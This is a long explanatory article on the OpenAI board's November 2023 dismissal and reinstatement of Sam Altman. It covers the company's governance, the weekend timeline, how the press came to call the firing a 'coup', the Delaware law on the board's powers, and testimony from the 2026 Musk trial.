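# Was Sam Altman's firing a "coup"? The disputed name for the OpenAI board's decision of November 2023

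## What happened at OpenAI in November 2023?

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of directors of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, dismissed Sam Altman, its chief executive and co-founder. By the following Tuesday night, the board had agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had voted against him were due to leave. Altman's allies and much of the press called the firing a "coup". Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and one of the directors who voted for it, answered that the board had done its duty. A coup is literally an illegal or forcible seizure of power, but business journalists also use the word for any sudden and secretly prepared removal of a leader. Whether either sense fits depends in part on who held power at OpenAI, which in 2023 was unusual for a company of its size.

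### A charity in control of a company

Altman, Sutskever, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system able to do the intellectual work that people do, benefits all of humanity. Its leaders later concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and in March 2019 they announced a "capped-profit" company that could raise the money (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn returns on their stakes up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. For the first round of investors, the cap was 100 times their investment.

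TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes OpenAI's layers of control, with the board of directors at the top. The board governed OpenAI, Inc., a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the American tax code. The charity controlled the capped-profit company, where most of the staff worked, through a managing company it wholly owned, OpenAI GP LLC. Employees and most investors held stakes in a holding company, while Microsoft held a minority stake in the capped-profit company. None of those stakes carried a vote on who sat on the charity's board.

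Every investor and employee had to accept in writing that the company's obligation to its charter, which sets out its mission, came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake as a result. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict.

By November 2023 Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI, but neither it nor the venture capital firms that had invested, including Sequoia Capital and Tiger Global, had a seat on the board. Unlike shareholders in an ordinary company, these investors could not vote the directors out. The board "can essentially take decisions unilaterally", Karen Brenner of New York University's business school told Confino (2023), in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*. The Economist's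 *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* reports that the directors were also responsible for deciding when OpenAI had achieved AGI, and that Microsoft's licence covered only technology from before that point.

The investors did have the capital, and Microsoft also had the computers. Confino noted at the time that Microsoft could withhold the computing resources that OpenAI's products ran on. This gave Microsoft a great deal of influence for a party with no vote, and that influence mattered within days.

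This arrangement has since changed. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the capped-profit company became a public benefit corporation with ordinary, uncapped shares in October 2025. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, still controlled the company and held 26% of its stock.

### Six directors, four votes

In November 2023 the nonprofit board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, Sutskever, and Greg Brockman, who was the company's president and the board's chairman. The other three were independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who had joined the board in 2018; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

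Sutskever and the three independent directors voted for the removal. The board had six members, so they needed all four votes for a majority.

Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis, both venture capitalists, and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, all left the board during 2023, and nobody had replaced them. On a board of nine, the four directors who fired Altman would have needed a fifth vote. It is not known how Hoffman, Zilis or Hurd would have voted. By the autumn, a dispute between Altman and the other directors was keeping the seats empty. They had been arguing for months over who should fill them, according to *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a New York Times reconstruction published in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser that drew on interviews with more than 25 people.

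### From the vote to the announcement

The four directors voted on the afternoon of Thursday 16 November, in a video call of about 15 minutes to which they did not invite Altman or Brockman. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, reported that all four signed a document that day ending Altman's employment and naming Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. The paperwork became public in 2026, when lawyers in Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI showed it to a jury. Accounts of the firing that seem to disagree by a day usually do so because some date it to the decision on the 16th and others to the announcement on the 17th.

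Altman learned of his firing around noon, California time, on Friday 17 November. He was in Las Vegas for a Formula One race and had joined a video call expecting to meet with Sutskever, but the three independent directors were also there. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, he asked, "How can I help?", and told the directors he would support an interim successor, but he kept that promise for only a few hours. Sutskever then told Brockman the news in a separate call.

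Almost at once, OpenAI (2023) gave the official reason for the removal in a public statement headed "OpenAI announces leadership transition". After "a deliberative review process", the board had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job. It no longer had confidence in his ability to lead. The directors gave no example of what he had concealed or misstated, and they did not accuse him of any crime or financial wrongdoing. They did explain their role, describing the charity as "the overall governing body for all OpenAI activities" and pointing out that the independent directors held no equity.

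OpenAI announced in mild terms that Altman would "depart" and that Brockman would be "stepping down as chairman" but keep his job as president. Neither man had chosen to give up his position. O'Brien (2023), reporting for the Associated Press the next morning, wrote that the company had "pushed out" Altman, and Confino wrote that Brockman's fellow directors had removed him from the board. Brockman resigned from the company later that Friday, and three senior researchers resigned after him.

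Hardly anyone outside the board had any warning, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had no time to object. According to Confino, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, learned of the firing about a minute before the public did. The New York Times reported that Murati called Microsoft's chief technology officer to say that an announcement was minutes away.

### The weekend

On Friday afternoon the directors joined a call with about 15 OpenAI executives, who wanted to know what Altman had done. The directors said he had lied to them but that they could not elaborate for legal reasons. One employee shouted that it was a "coup", and the executives said they would all leave unless the board resigned that night. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, describes a similar ultimatum. In its account, Murati, whom the board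 had chosen as interim chief executive the day before the announcement, joined other executives in giving the directors 30 minutes to explain themselves or resign.

The directors were shaken, and just before eight on Saturday morning, 18 November, D'Angelo and McCauley telephoned Altman, who was back at his house in San Francisco, and asked him to help stabilise the company. More than two dozen of his supporters gathered there that day to lobby for his return. Murati joined them and told the board that she could no longer serve as interim chief executive. The directors were now willing to consider having Altman back, but they wanted new board members who could keep him in check. They also began looking for another interim chief executive in case the talks failed.

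On Sunday 19 November Altman went to OpenAI's offices expecting to announce his return, while the three independent directors negotiated from their homes. The talks failed for the time being because the two sides could not agree on who should join the board, whether Altman should have a seat on it, or whether a law firm should review his conduct. That evening the directors chose Emmett Shear, a founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, to replace Murati as interim chief executive. They also said in a statement that the board "firmly stands by its decision".

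Exactly when Altman learned this is unclear. In text messages shown at the 2026 trial, he asked Murati whether things looked "directionally good or bad". "Directionally very bad," she replied, and told him the new man was a "rando twitch guy". Field puts the exchange at around 2:30 on Monday morning, some hours later than the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's chronology suggests. Different time zones may explain part of the gap.

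Shortly before midnight on Sunday, Nadella posted on X that Microsoft was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI laboratory, and he invited other OpenAI employees to join them.

### The staff letter and the share sale

By Monday morning, 20 November, OpenAI's employees were signing a letter to the board demanding that the directors resign and reinstate Altman and Brockman. "Your actions have made it obvious that you are incapable of overseeing OpenAI," they wrote, in the text published in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. They warned that they "may choose to resign" and join Altman at Microsoft if the board did not meet their demands. Murati signed first. Sutskever, who had changed sides, also signed, leaving only the three independent directors defending the decision.

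The number of signatures depends on when they were counted. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reports around 500 at the outset and more than 700 by Monday afternoon. The figure most often quoted is 745 of 770 employees. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) gives 747 of 770 by the end of Monday, and Field (2026) gives more than 750. The differences hardly matter, since 745 of 770 is just under 97%, and even 700 would be more than 90%.

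It is hard to say how many of the signatories would have left. They had said only that they might resign, and Microsoft had offered to hire all of them, so leaving would not have put them out of work. The threat was never tested, but the directors had to take it seriously because their charity would have controlled very little without OpenAI's researchers and engineers.

Many employees also had a financial stake in the outcome. Before the firing, the venture capital firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to lead a share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. It was a tender offer, in which outside investors buy stakes from existing holders, so staff could have sold theirs for cash. The firing put the sale at risk, and a mass move to Microsoft would presumably have ended it. An employee hoping to sell therefore stood to gain from the letter only if the board gave in. This doesn't show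 why any particular person signed, and loyalty to Altman or anger at an unexplained decision could have been enough. But the near-unanimity of the staff was not a disinterested verdict on the board. The sale was revived after Altman's reinstatement.

### The reinstatement

D'Angelo and Altman spoke directly on Tuesday 21 November. D'Angelo proposed Larry Summers, the economist and former Treasury secretary, as a new director, and Altman liked the idea. Altman then dropped his demand for a board seat and accepted an independent investigation into his leadership and his dismissal. They reached a deal late that evening. Some accounts date it to 22 November, which is correct in Eastern time. Gordon (2023) published the news in *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* at 1:51 a.m. Eastern time, which was 10:51 p.m. on Tuesday in San Francisco.

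Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman also rejoined the company, but neither regained his board seat. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman of a new three-member board with Summers and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, so D'Angelo was the only remaining director who had voted to remove Altman.

The change became formal on 29 November, when OpenAI published messages to staff from Altman and Taylor in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*. Altman wrote that the company had not lost a single employee. Microsoft, which had learned of the firing about a minute before the public, would now have a non-voting observer at board meetings. Taylor promised that a board committee would oversee a review of the recent events. On 8 December he announced that he and Summers, the committee's two members,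 had chosen the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it.

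## Who called the firing a "coup", and what did Sutskever answer?

OpenAI employees were the first people recorded calling the firing a "coup". On the afternoon of Friday 17 November 2023, within hours of the announcement, they used the word to the directors on the executives' call and to Sutskever at a staff meeting. That night the technology journalist Kara Swisher spread it to a much larger audience on X, mostly attributing it to her sources. Investors then called the firing a coup under their own names, and by Monday several news outlets were using the word without quotation marks.

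### Kara Swisher's posts

Gruber (2023), a technology blogger, quoted the best known of Swisher's Friday-night posts. Swisher wrote that her sources had told her the "profit direction" of the company under Altman, and the speed of its work, were at odds with a nonprofit side that wanted more caution. "One person on the Sam side called it a 'coup,'" she continued, while another said it was the right move. Her wording doesn't make clear whether the second person was also on Altman's side.

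She then reported that the directors who voted against Altman had found him "manipulative and headstrong". That "sounds like a typical SV CEO to me", she wrote, meaning a Silicon Valley chief executive, though OpenAI "might not be a typical SV company". She wrote that the directors had "a lot of explaining to do". *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (2023), a blog's running collection of press extracts, includes further posts in which she put Sutskever at the centre of events and said he had won the board over amid growing tension with Altman and Brockman about "role and influence". She also identified OpenAI's developer conference on 6 November as the moment when Altman pushed "too far, too fast".

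Swisher did use the word once in her own voice, rather than passing on what others had said. Slashdot's *What Exactly Happened At OpenAI?*, a digest of other outlets' reports, quotes her calling the firing a "badly managed coup de Sam". The phrase is a pun on *coup d'état*, and she was complaining about bad management. Slashdot doesn't say when she made the remark, so it could have come before or after the post about the person on "the Sam side".

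Over the following days she became more of a participant. She posted the staff letter on X on Monday 20 November (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*). According to Disconnect's *Kara Swisher's story about Sam Altman is falling apart* (2024), she also went on CNN, called the board "incompetent" and argued that it should resign. The article accuses her of helping to build a story in which Altman's rivals on the board had carried out a "coup" with no legitimate reason.

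Part of the accusation against Swisher is unfair. Disconnect quotes the "typical" remark without its second half, in which she allowed that OpenAI might be a different kind of company. It also says she framed the firing as a fight between AI optimists and "doomers", but on CNN she called the supposed conflict between speed and safety a "false dichotomy" (quoted in Slashdot's *Does OpenAI's Origins Explain the Sam Altman Drama?*). The charge of partiality is stronger. A journalist who calls for directors to resign in the middle of a dispute has taken a side in it. Swisher is also open in her memoir, *Burn Book*, about liking Altman, whom she met in 2005. Altman appeared with her at an event to promote the book, which according to Disconnect repeats her account of the firing.

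### Investors and founders

Ron Conway, a veteran startup investor, used the word himself late on Friday, when he posted that the firing was "a Board coup that we have not seen the likes of since 1985", the year Apple's board pushed out Steve Jobs. He also called the firing "shocking", "irresponsible" and unfair to Altman, Brockman and OpenAI's staff.

Conway's comparison with Jobs's departure from Apple is weaker than it sounds. *Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman’s firing the biggest tech scandal* (Lichtenberg and Ivanova, 2023) retold the Apple story alongside Conway's post. In 1985 Jobs was running Apple with John Sculley, whom he had recruited from Pepsi. Two of the company's computers, the Lisa and the Macintosh, had sold worse than expected, and the two men took their differences to the board. The board sided with Sculley, and Jobs left at once, though people still disagree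 about whether he quit or lost his job. The directors were choosing between two executives who had both brought the quarrel to them, which is far from an illegal seizure of power. The looser business sense of "coup", which depends on secrecy and surprise, fits Altman's removal better than Jobs's, because OpenAI's directors gave Altman no warning and no hearing.

Ashlee Vance, a writer at Bloomberg, also drew a comparison with Apple that weekend, but he did not use the word "coup". He likened the firing to Apple firing Steve Jobs after the iPhone had become a best-seller. He was objecting to the directors' business judgement, and his objection would hold even if they had acted openly.

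Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote that if this was "some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had destroyed $80 billion of value and investors would sue. "Decel" is slang for somebody who wants to slow AI down. "EA" stands for effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose members try to work out where money and effort will do the most good. Many of them regard advanced AI as a threat to human survival. The EA label was damaging in November 2023 because the movement's most famous donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, was awaiting sentencing for fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX.

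Armstrong's post was conditional, and the evidence for his theory was thin. *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism* (Roberts, 2023) reported that two directors, McCauley and Toner, had ties to effective altruism, but could not say whether Sutskever belonged to the movement and acknowledged that its role in the firing was hard to know. McCauley and Toner had only two of the four votes needed to remove Altman. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, had also told staff on Saturday that the firing was not a response to anything in the company's safety practices.

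Several of Altman's public defenders had known him or his circle for years. Eric Newcomer, who writes a newsletter about startups, noted that weekend that Armstrong and Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, had both defended Altman. Their companies were among the most valuable to have come through Y Combinator, the startup programme Altman used to run. Newcomer said that anyone following the news or X would have thought Altman's return was already settled, but his own sources told him that some directors sincerely believed they could not oversee the company because they could not trust what Altman told them. Conway had posted within hours of the firing, when hardly anyone outside the board could have weighed its reasons, so he could fairly object to how sudden it was but could not judge whether the directors had a case.

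### "There's been an evil coup"

Evidence from 2026 suggests that Altman and Brockman may have spread the word "coup" themselves. On 7 May, the jury in Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI watched parts of a video deposition by Tasha McCauley. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she testified that after the firing she and other directors heard reports of the two men telephoning OpenAI employees and saying, "There's been an evil coup."

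This is hearsay, because McCauley did not listen to the calls and was describing what other people had told the directors. Her account is evidence of what the directors believed at the time, but much weaker evidence of what Altman or Brockman said. It also does not include the time of the calls. If the two men began calling early on Friday afternoon, employees could have picked up the word from them before the staff meeting, but if they began later, they may have been repeating what employees were already saying.

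In public the pair used milder language. Their joint statement on Friday night said they were "shocked and saddened by what the board did today" and did not mention a "coup". On Saturday Altman joked on X that if he started "going off", the board should come after him for the full value of his shares, of which he had almost none. At the trial he testified that the firing "felt like an incredible betrayal", according to California Insider.

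### How the quotation marks disappeared

Fortune's use of the word "coup" changed in less than two days. At 5:19 p.m. Eastern time on Saturday 18 November, Lichtenberg and Ivanova wrote of a "boardroom coup, as some have described it", and put an "if" in front of it. Two hours later, the site published Oreskovic's *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (2023), with 'boardroom coup' in quotation marks in the full headline. Oreskovic never repeated the phrase in the article or attributed it to anyone. At 9:46 on Monday morning, Roberts wrote that Altman had been "deposed in a shocking coup", without quotation marks around the phrase or attribution.

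Fortune's writers used different terms for the firing. An hour after Roberts's piece appeared, Hetzner and Ivanova covered the same events using "ouster" and "dismissal", although they said Sutskever was believed to have been the board's "ringleader".

Business Insider's *This is the wildest coup in Silicon Valley history* (2023) went furthest, using the word as a plain description in its Monday headline. The article seems to apply "coup" to the whole weekend, including the failed talks and the appointment of a second interim chief executive. It calls Sutskever the coup's "supposed orchestrator", and Roberts likewise wrote that Sutskever "reportedly led the coup". Both hedged about who had led it but took for granted that there had been a "coup".

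Some uses of "coup" came from paraphrasing other reports. Benj Edwards reported in Ars Technica that Sutskever had "likely orchestrated" the "ousting" because he was worried about how fast and how safely the company was releasing its technology. The newsletter Where's Your Ed At quoted the end of Edwards's sentence and credited Ars Technica, but dropped "likely" and replaced "ousting" with "coup", writing that Sutskever had "led the coup". Readers of the newsletter would have thought that Ars Technica had called the firing a coup.

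The Information, a subscription news site, also went from reporting the word to using it. On the day of the firing, it reported the word as a question from OpenAI's employees. Once Altman was back, its weekend newsletter called Toner one of the "coup organizers" in an item about how badly San Francisco had slept that week. Soon afterwards, Columbia Journalism Review, a magazine about the press, wrote of a "surprise coup by the company's board". In the same sentence, it quoted the board as saying that Altman had been "less than candid", but the directors' phrase was "not consistently candid".

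Other reporters used plainer words. Emily Chang and her colleagues at Bloomberg wrote about efforts to "reinstate" Altman, and Will Knight and Steven Levy of WIRED called him "the ousted CEO". Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, rejected the idea behind the word "coup" on Monday. He argued that OpenAI's board had no duty to make money, and that if it believed Altman was not serving the mission, it was "in fact doing its job" by firing him. A reader's comment titled "Not a coup", one of the most highly rated below Slashdot's digest, made much the same point.

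Between Saturday and Monday, the talks failed and most of the staff revolted, but nothing emerged to show that the directors had exceeded their powers. The spread of "coup" through the press that weekend is therefore poor evidence that the word was right. Journalists were repeating their sources and each other, and the word was short enough to fit in a headline.

### What Sutskever told the staff

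Sutskever answered the accusation more directly than any other director. At a hastily called staff meeting on Friday afternoon, at least two employees asked him whether the firing amounted to a "coup" or a "hostile takeover", according to a transcript that The Information reported on. A hostile takeover is the purchase of a company against its directors' wishes, so that phrase poorly described directors who already controlled OpenAI and had bought nothing. Some employees took the question to imply that Sutskever had acted because he thought Altman was turning the technology into products too quickly for safety.

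Sutskever replied, "You can call it this way," according to the passage reproduced on Slashdot. He said he could understand why they had chosen the word, but he disagreed with it: "This was the board doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit." Someone then asked whether "these backroom removals" were a good way to govern the most important company in the world. He agreed that there was "not an ideal element to it", and added, "100%."

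Kevin Roose of the New York Times gave a shorter account, based on a person briefed on the meeting. In that account, which Gruber quotes, Sutskever "dismissed" the talk of a "hostile takeover" and said the firing was necessary to protect the mission. He is more accommodating in the transcript, where he accepts that a secretly prepared removal was not ideal but still defends its purpose.

Sutskever told the staff why the board had acted, but in the published part of his reply he did not explain what entitled it to act. Somebody using "coup" in its literal sense would need that explanation, because good motives don't establish authority. Directors can exceed their powers even when they act from a sense of duty, and acting out of ambition or spite does not by itself mean they have exceeded them.

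Sutskever also told the staff little about Altman's conduct. Kali Hays of Business Insider reported that he later gave employees two explanations, both of which he was said to have received from the board. The first was that Altman had given two people the same project, and the second was that he had told two directors different things about a member of staff. It is odd that Sutskever presented these as other people's reasons, since he had cast one of the four votes and his sworn accounts of 2025 and 2026 are much fuller. The employees were unimpressed, and one of Hays's sources said the prevailing theory inside the company was that the firing had been a straightforward "coup".

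### Whether his regret conceded the point

On Monday 20 November Sutskever publicly changed sides, writing on X, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." He said he had never meant to harm OpenAI and would do everything he could to reunite the company. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, by the technology journalist Casey Newton, described this as an apology "for his role in the coup". The word "coup" was Newton's, and Sutskever did not retract what he had said on Friday about the board's duty.

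Sutskever could regret the decision and still believe he had the right to make it. By Monday morning Altman and Brockman had an offer from Microsoft, and hundreds of employees were threatening to follow them. The harm that Sutskever said he had never intended was obvious, and it is enough to explain his regret.

His signature on the staff letter is harder to reconcile with his answer on Friday, when he told the staff that the firing served OpenAI's mission. The letter, which he signed three days later, said that the firing had undermined that mission, and accused the directors of negotiating in bad faith and failing to produce evidence against Altman. It said that they lacked "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees". Sutskever was still a director, so he was demanding his own resignation along with the others'.

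By signing the letter, Sutskever retreated seriously on whether the decision was wise and whether the directors were fit for their jobs. The letter did not accuse them of seizing power that belonged to someone else. It called on them to resign and to reinstate Altman and Brockman, which makes sense only if they had the power to do so. His signature is good evidence that he had come to think the firing was a disaster, but very little evidence of whether he now thought it was a "coup".

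### The board's public silence

After Sutskever changed sides, nobody on the board publicly answered the accusation. The three independent directors had cited legal reasons on Friday for saying no more, and they still gave no example of what Altman had done.

Lightcap's memo made the board's position worse. He told employees that the firing had nothing to do with "malfeasance" or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices, and blamed a "breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". Lightcap was a manager, not a director, but for several days his explanation was the most specific one in circulation, and it ruled out nearly every reason that an outsider might have thought serious enough to justify the firing. Newton wrote that the various statements had together "all but" exonerated Altman. He also wrote that the board's silence had made Altman the hero of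 the story, looking like "a deposed elected official" whom popular support was about to return to office.

Altman was an employee appointed by the board, but if people picture him as an elected leader, "coup" follows naturally. The directors could have challenged that picture by explaining publicly who answered to whom at OpenAI, but they did not try. Business Insider observed on Monday that "Silicon Valley and its hangers-on" had filled the silence. Its one extended example was Babak Nivi, a founder of the investment platform AngelList, who urged all of OpenAI's employees to quit and called the board "incompetent beyond measure".

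When a director's reasoning did become public, it lacked the context that might have made it persuasive. Over the weekend, executives had warned the board that its actions could cause the company to collapse. Keach Hagey and her colleagues at the Wall Street Journal reported that Toner replied, "That would actually be consistent with the mission." This was a defensible reading of the charity's mission, which took priority over the business. But to employees whose jobs and shares depended on that business, it must have sounded as though the directors did not care what happened to them.

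The press began to report the board's concerns more fully just after Altman got his job back. According to Disconnect, the Washington Post's sources said the directors had worried that he was trying to remove checks on his own power, and that he showed "a pattern of consistent and subtle manipulation".

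## Did the board have the right to fire Altman, and does that settle the question?

The directors almost certainly had the power to fire Altman, although no court ever ruled on it. But many people who called the firing a "coup" objected that the directors had handled it unfairly or that Altman had done nothing to deserve it. A board can act within its powers and still be unfair or mistaken, so the legal answer settles only part of the accusation.

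### What four directors could do

OpenAI, Inc., a Delaware corporation, had to register as a charity in California, so its early bylaws are public. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) includes the version adopted in January 2016. Under those bylaws, the chief executive serves "at the pleasure of the Board", which can dismiss any officer with or without cause. Altman was also a director, and only the corporation's "members", the nonprofit counterpart of shareholders, could remove a director. The bylaws made the directors the members, so the same six people held both powers in November 2023. But they had to use a different procedure for each, which matters because nobody invited Altman or Brockman to the video call on 16 November.

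To dismiss a chief executive, the directors had to act as a board. Both the bylaws and Delaware's *General Corporation Law* require either a majority vote at a proper meeting or the written consent of every director. The bylaws also required that each director get 48 hours' notice of a special meeting. Four of the six directors were a majority, but a call that the other two knew nothing about was not a proper meeting.

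The directors had more freedom when acting as members, because a majority could then remove a director by signing a written consent, without a meeting or notice. The Delaware Code contains the same rule. Press accounts that said a majority could remove a director this way were therefore right, but the rule did not cover Altman's job as chief executive.

The four directors could have avoided this difficulty in two steps. First, acting as members, they could have signed a consent removing Altman and Brockman from the board. Then, as the only remaining directors, they could have dismissed Altman as chief executive by unanimous written consent. Delaware law lets people sign a consent that takes effect later, so they could have signed both documents at one sitting.

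The document all four signed on 16 November fits this route but doesn't prove they followed it. Fortune reported that the directors removed Brockman from the board shortly after firing Altman. If Brockman was still a director when Altman's dismissal took effect, the four were not yet the whole board, and the dismissal had a technical flaw. Fortune also pointed out that a board's chairman usually decides when and where it meets, but under the 2016 bylaws any two directors could call a special meeting. The four therefore didn't need Brockman's permission to hold one, though they did need to tell him about it.

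Delaware law requires "prompt notice" to members who did not sign a consent. Altman and Brockman learned of the decision the next day, which should count as prompt.

OpenAI's 2016 bylaws capped the board at seven directors, but it had nine at the start of 2023, so OpenAI must have either changed the bylaws by then or ignored them. If it changed them to raise the cap, it could also have changed the rules on removal. Under OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, its founding document, the corporation "shall not have any members", so Altman's lawyers could have argued that the directors had no power to act as members. But that argument would also have implied that no director had been validly elected, because under the bylaws only members could elect directors.

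### When following the rules is not enough

A Delaware court can undo a removal that complied with the bylaws if some directors deceived the others. In *Ghatty v. Mudili* (2025), three of the five directors of a company called Altumind had voted to remove the other two as officers. The notice of the meeting complied with the bylaws, but it did not mention the removals and proposed a bigger role for one of the two men. Vice Chancellor Will ruled that both men remained officers. She rejected the argument that the notice made no difference because the two would have lost the vote anyway. Proper notice would have given them a chance to consult a lawyer or change a colleague's mind.

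Altman and Brockman lost the same chance. They would have had a strong case if the four directors relied on a special meeting to fire Altman, but a much weaker one if the directors used a written consent, which requires no advance notice under Delaware law. The four had also made their decision before Friday's call, so nobody tricked Altman into attending a meeting where he lost a vote.

A chief executive has no general right to a warning. In 2014 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the removal of a chief executive without notice, although this happened at a regular board meeting, for which directors need not circulate an agenda. The law-journal article *Klaassen v. Allegro Dev. Corp* compares him to an airline passenger removed from his seat without warning. The court also held that a removal achieved by deception is "voidable", meaning it stands unless someone successfully challenges it.

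Altman and Brockman could have asked Delaware's Court of Chancery to decide whether their removals were valid. They negotiated instead, and the reinstatement left them with little reason to sue. The 2026 trial didn't settle the question either, because Musk's claims concerned OpenAI's turn towards profit, not the firing. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed the claims.

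### The duty to judge a chief executive

The nonprofit law specialists Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024) went further, arguing in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* that the directors may have been doing what the law required of them. The three complained that press coverage had "focused on the wrong actor", Altman, instead of the charity. Directors owe their fiduciary duties, the legal duties of care and loyalty, to the charity and its purposes. The directors who fired Altman seemed worried that they could no longer supervise him or tell whether he was serving those purposes. If so, the three wrote, the directors "were acting responsibly".

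That "if" matters because the directors had told the public almost nothing about their reasons by early 2024. The argument still helps correct the idea that the board had turned on its own company.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, gave similar evidence at the trial on 7 May 2026. He told the jury that selecting and evaluating the chief executive is one of a nonprofit board's most important responsibilities, and that a board may properly fire a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. Musk's side, which wanted Altman out of OpenAI's leadership, was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 so far, according to Piedmont Exedra. But his general point was orthodox, and Aprill and her colleagues had made much the same case two years earlier.

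Schizer's opinions about Altman himself call for more caution because he was answering hypothetical questions. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him to assume that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer replied that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer applies to Altman only if that assumption is true. Sutskever, who had made a similar allegation to the directors in 2023, later admitted that he did not know whether the review had taken place.

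### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever testified on 1 October 2025, in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit, that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year before the firing. He was waiting for a time when most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which came after directors left in 2023. He thought "planning" was the wrong word, because the idea had not seemed feasible until then.

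After Sutskever discussed Altman with the independent directors, at least one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots to support his claims. He produced a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever believed the right response was "termination". He sent the memo only to the three independent directors, by a form of disappearing email because he feared leaks, and wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

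Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever testified at trial on 11 May that he had spent about a year collecting evidence for the board. In his deposition, he said he had been thinking about Altman's removal for that long, and that he gathered the screenshots after the directors asked for them. Reuters' account makes the firing look much more like a plot than the deposition does.

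The memo's serious weakness was that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever did not check her account with the other people involved. Murati had passed on one allegation, about Altman's departure from Y Combinator, that she had heard from Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He also did not speak to Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive whose opinion was at issue in the GPT-4 Turbo allegation. When asked why he had not approached the people he named, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He told the lawyers that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

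### Secrecy and the missing hearing

Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". The fear was reasonable, because Altman had enough support to reverse his firing within days and could probably have stopped the vote if he had known it was coming.

But Altman's supporters were angry partly because the firing was sudden and unexplained, so the secrecy also helped cause the revolt that defeated the directors. The directors needed to surprise Altman before the vote, but they still owed him a hearing. They could have put him on leave and asked a law firm to question him, Murati and the others named in the memo. That might have failed too, but they would have had something to tell the executives who demanded an explanation on Friday afternoon.

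Sutskever said in the deposition that the process was "rushed", which he blamed on the board's inexperience "in board matters". At the trial he stood by his reasons for wanting Altman out. According to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, he testified that a company whose executives lack correct information is not "conducive to reach any grand goal". He also criticised the other directors for accepting "legal advice that wasn't very good". *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) reports that governance experts thought poor governance was more likely to blame than the lawyers.

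Nadella was harsher. "It was sort of amateur city as far as I'm concerned," he testified, according to The Slop News, and added that he "never got clarity" about why the board had fired Altman. He was hardly neutral, since he had offered Altman a job that weekend, and Microsoft had no right to advance notice. But OpenAI depended on Microsoft's computers, so giving Nadella only a minute's warning was reckless, even if the directors presumably feared he would tell Altman.

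### Whether Altman deserved to lose his job

Toner and McCauley gave the jury reasons that they had not given the public in 2023. Toner cited concerns about Altman's "honesty and candor" and "his resistance of board oversight" (Fortune, 2026). The Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports her testimony that the directors found out about the launch from social media. This is good evidence that Altman kept the board poorly informed, but it doesn't by itself show that he lied, since he could have failed to tell the directors about the launch without telling them anything false.

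McCauley made the graver accusation. According to Piedmont Exedra, she testified that the board had "buckets of concerns", including lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior managers. She blamed Altman's behaviour for "repeated crisis events" and said the board was hearing that others at the company had begun to copy his dishonesty. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. If those doubts were well founded, they would be reason enough to replace him, because the board met only occasionally and depended on its chief executive for information.

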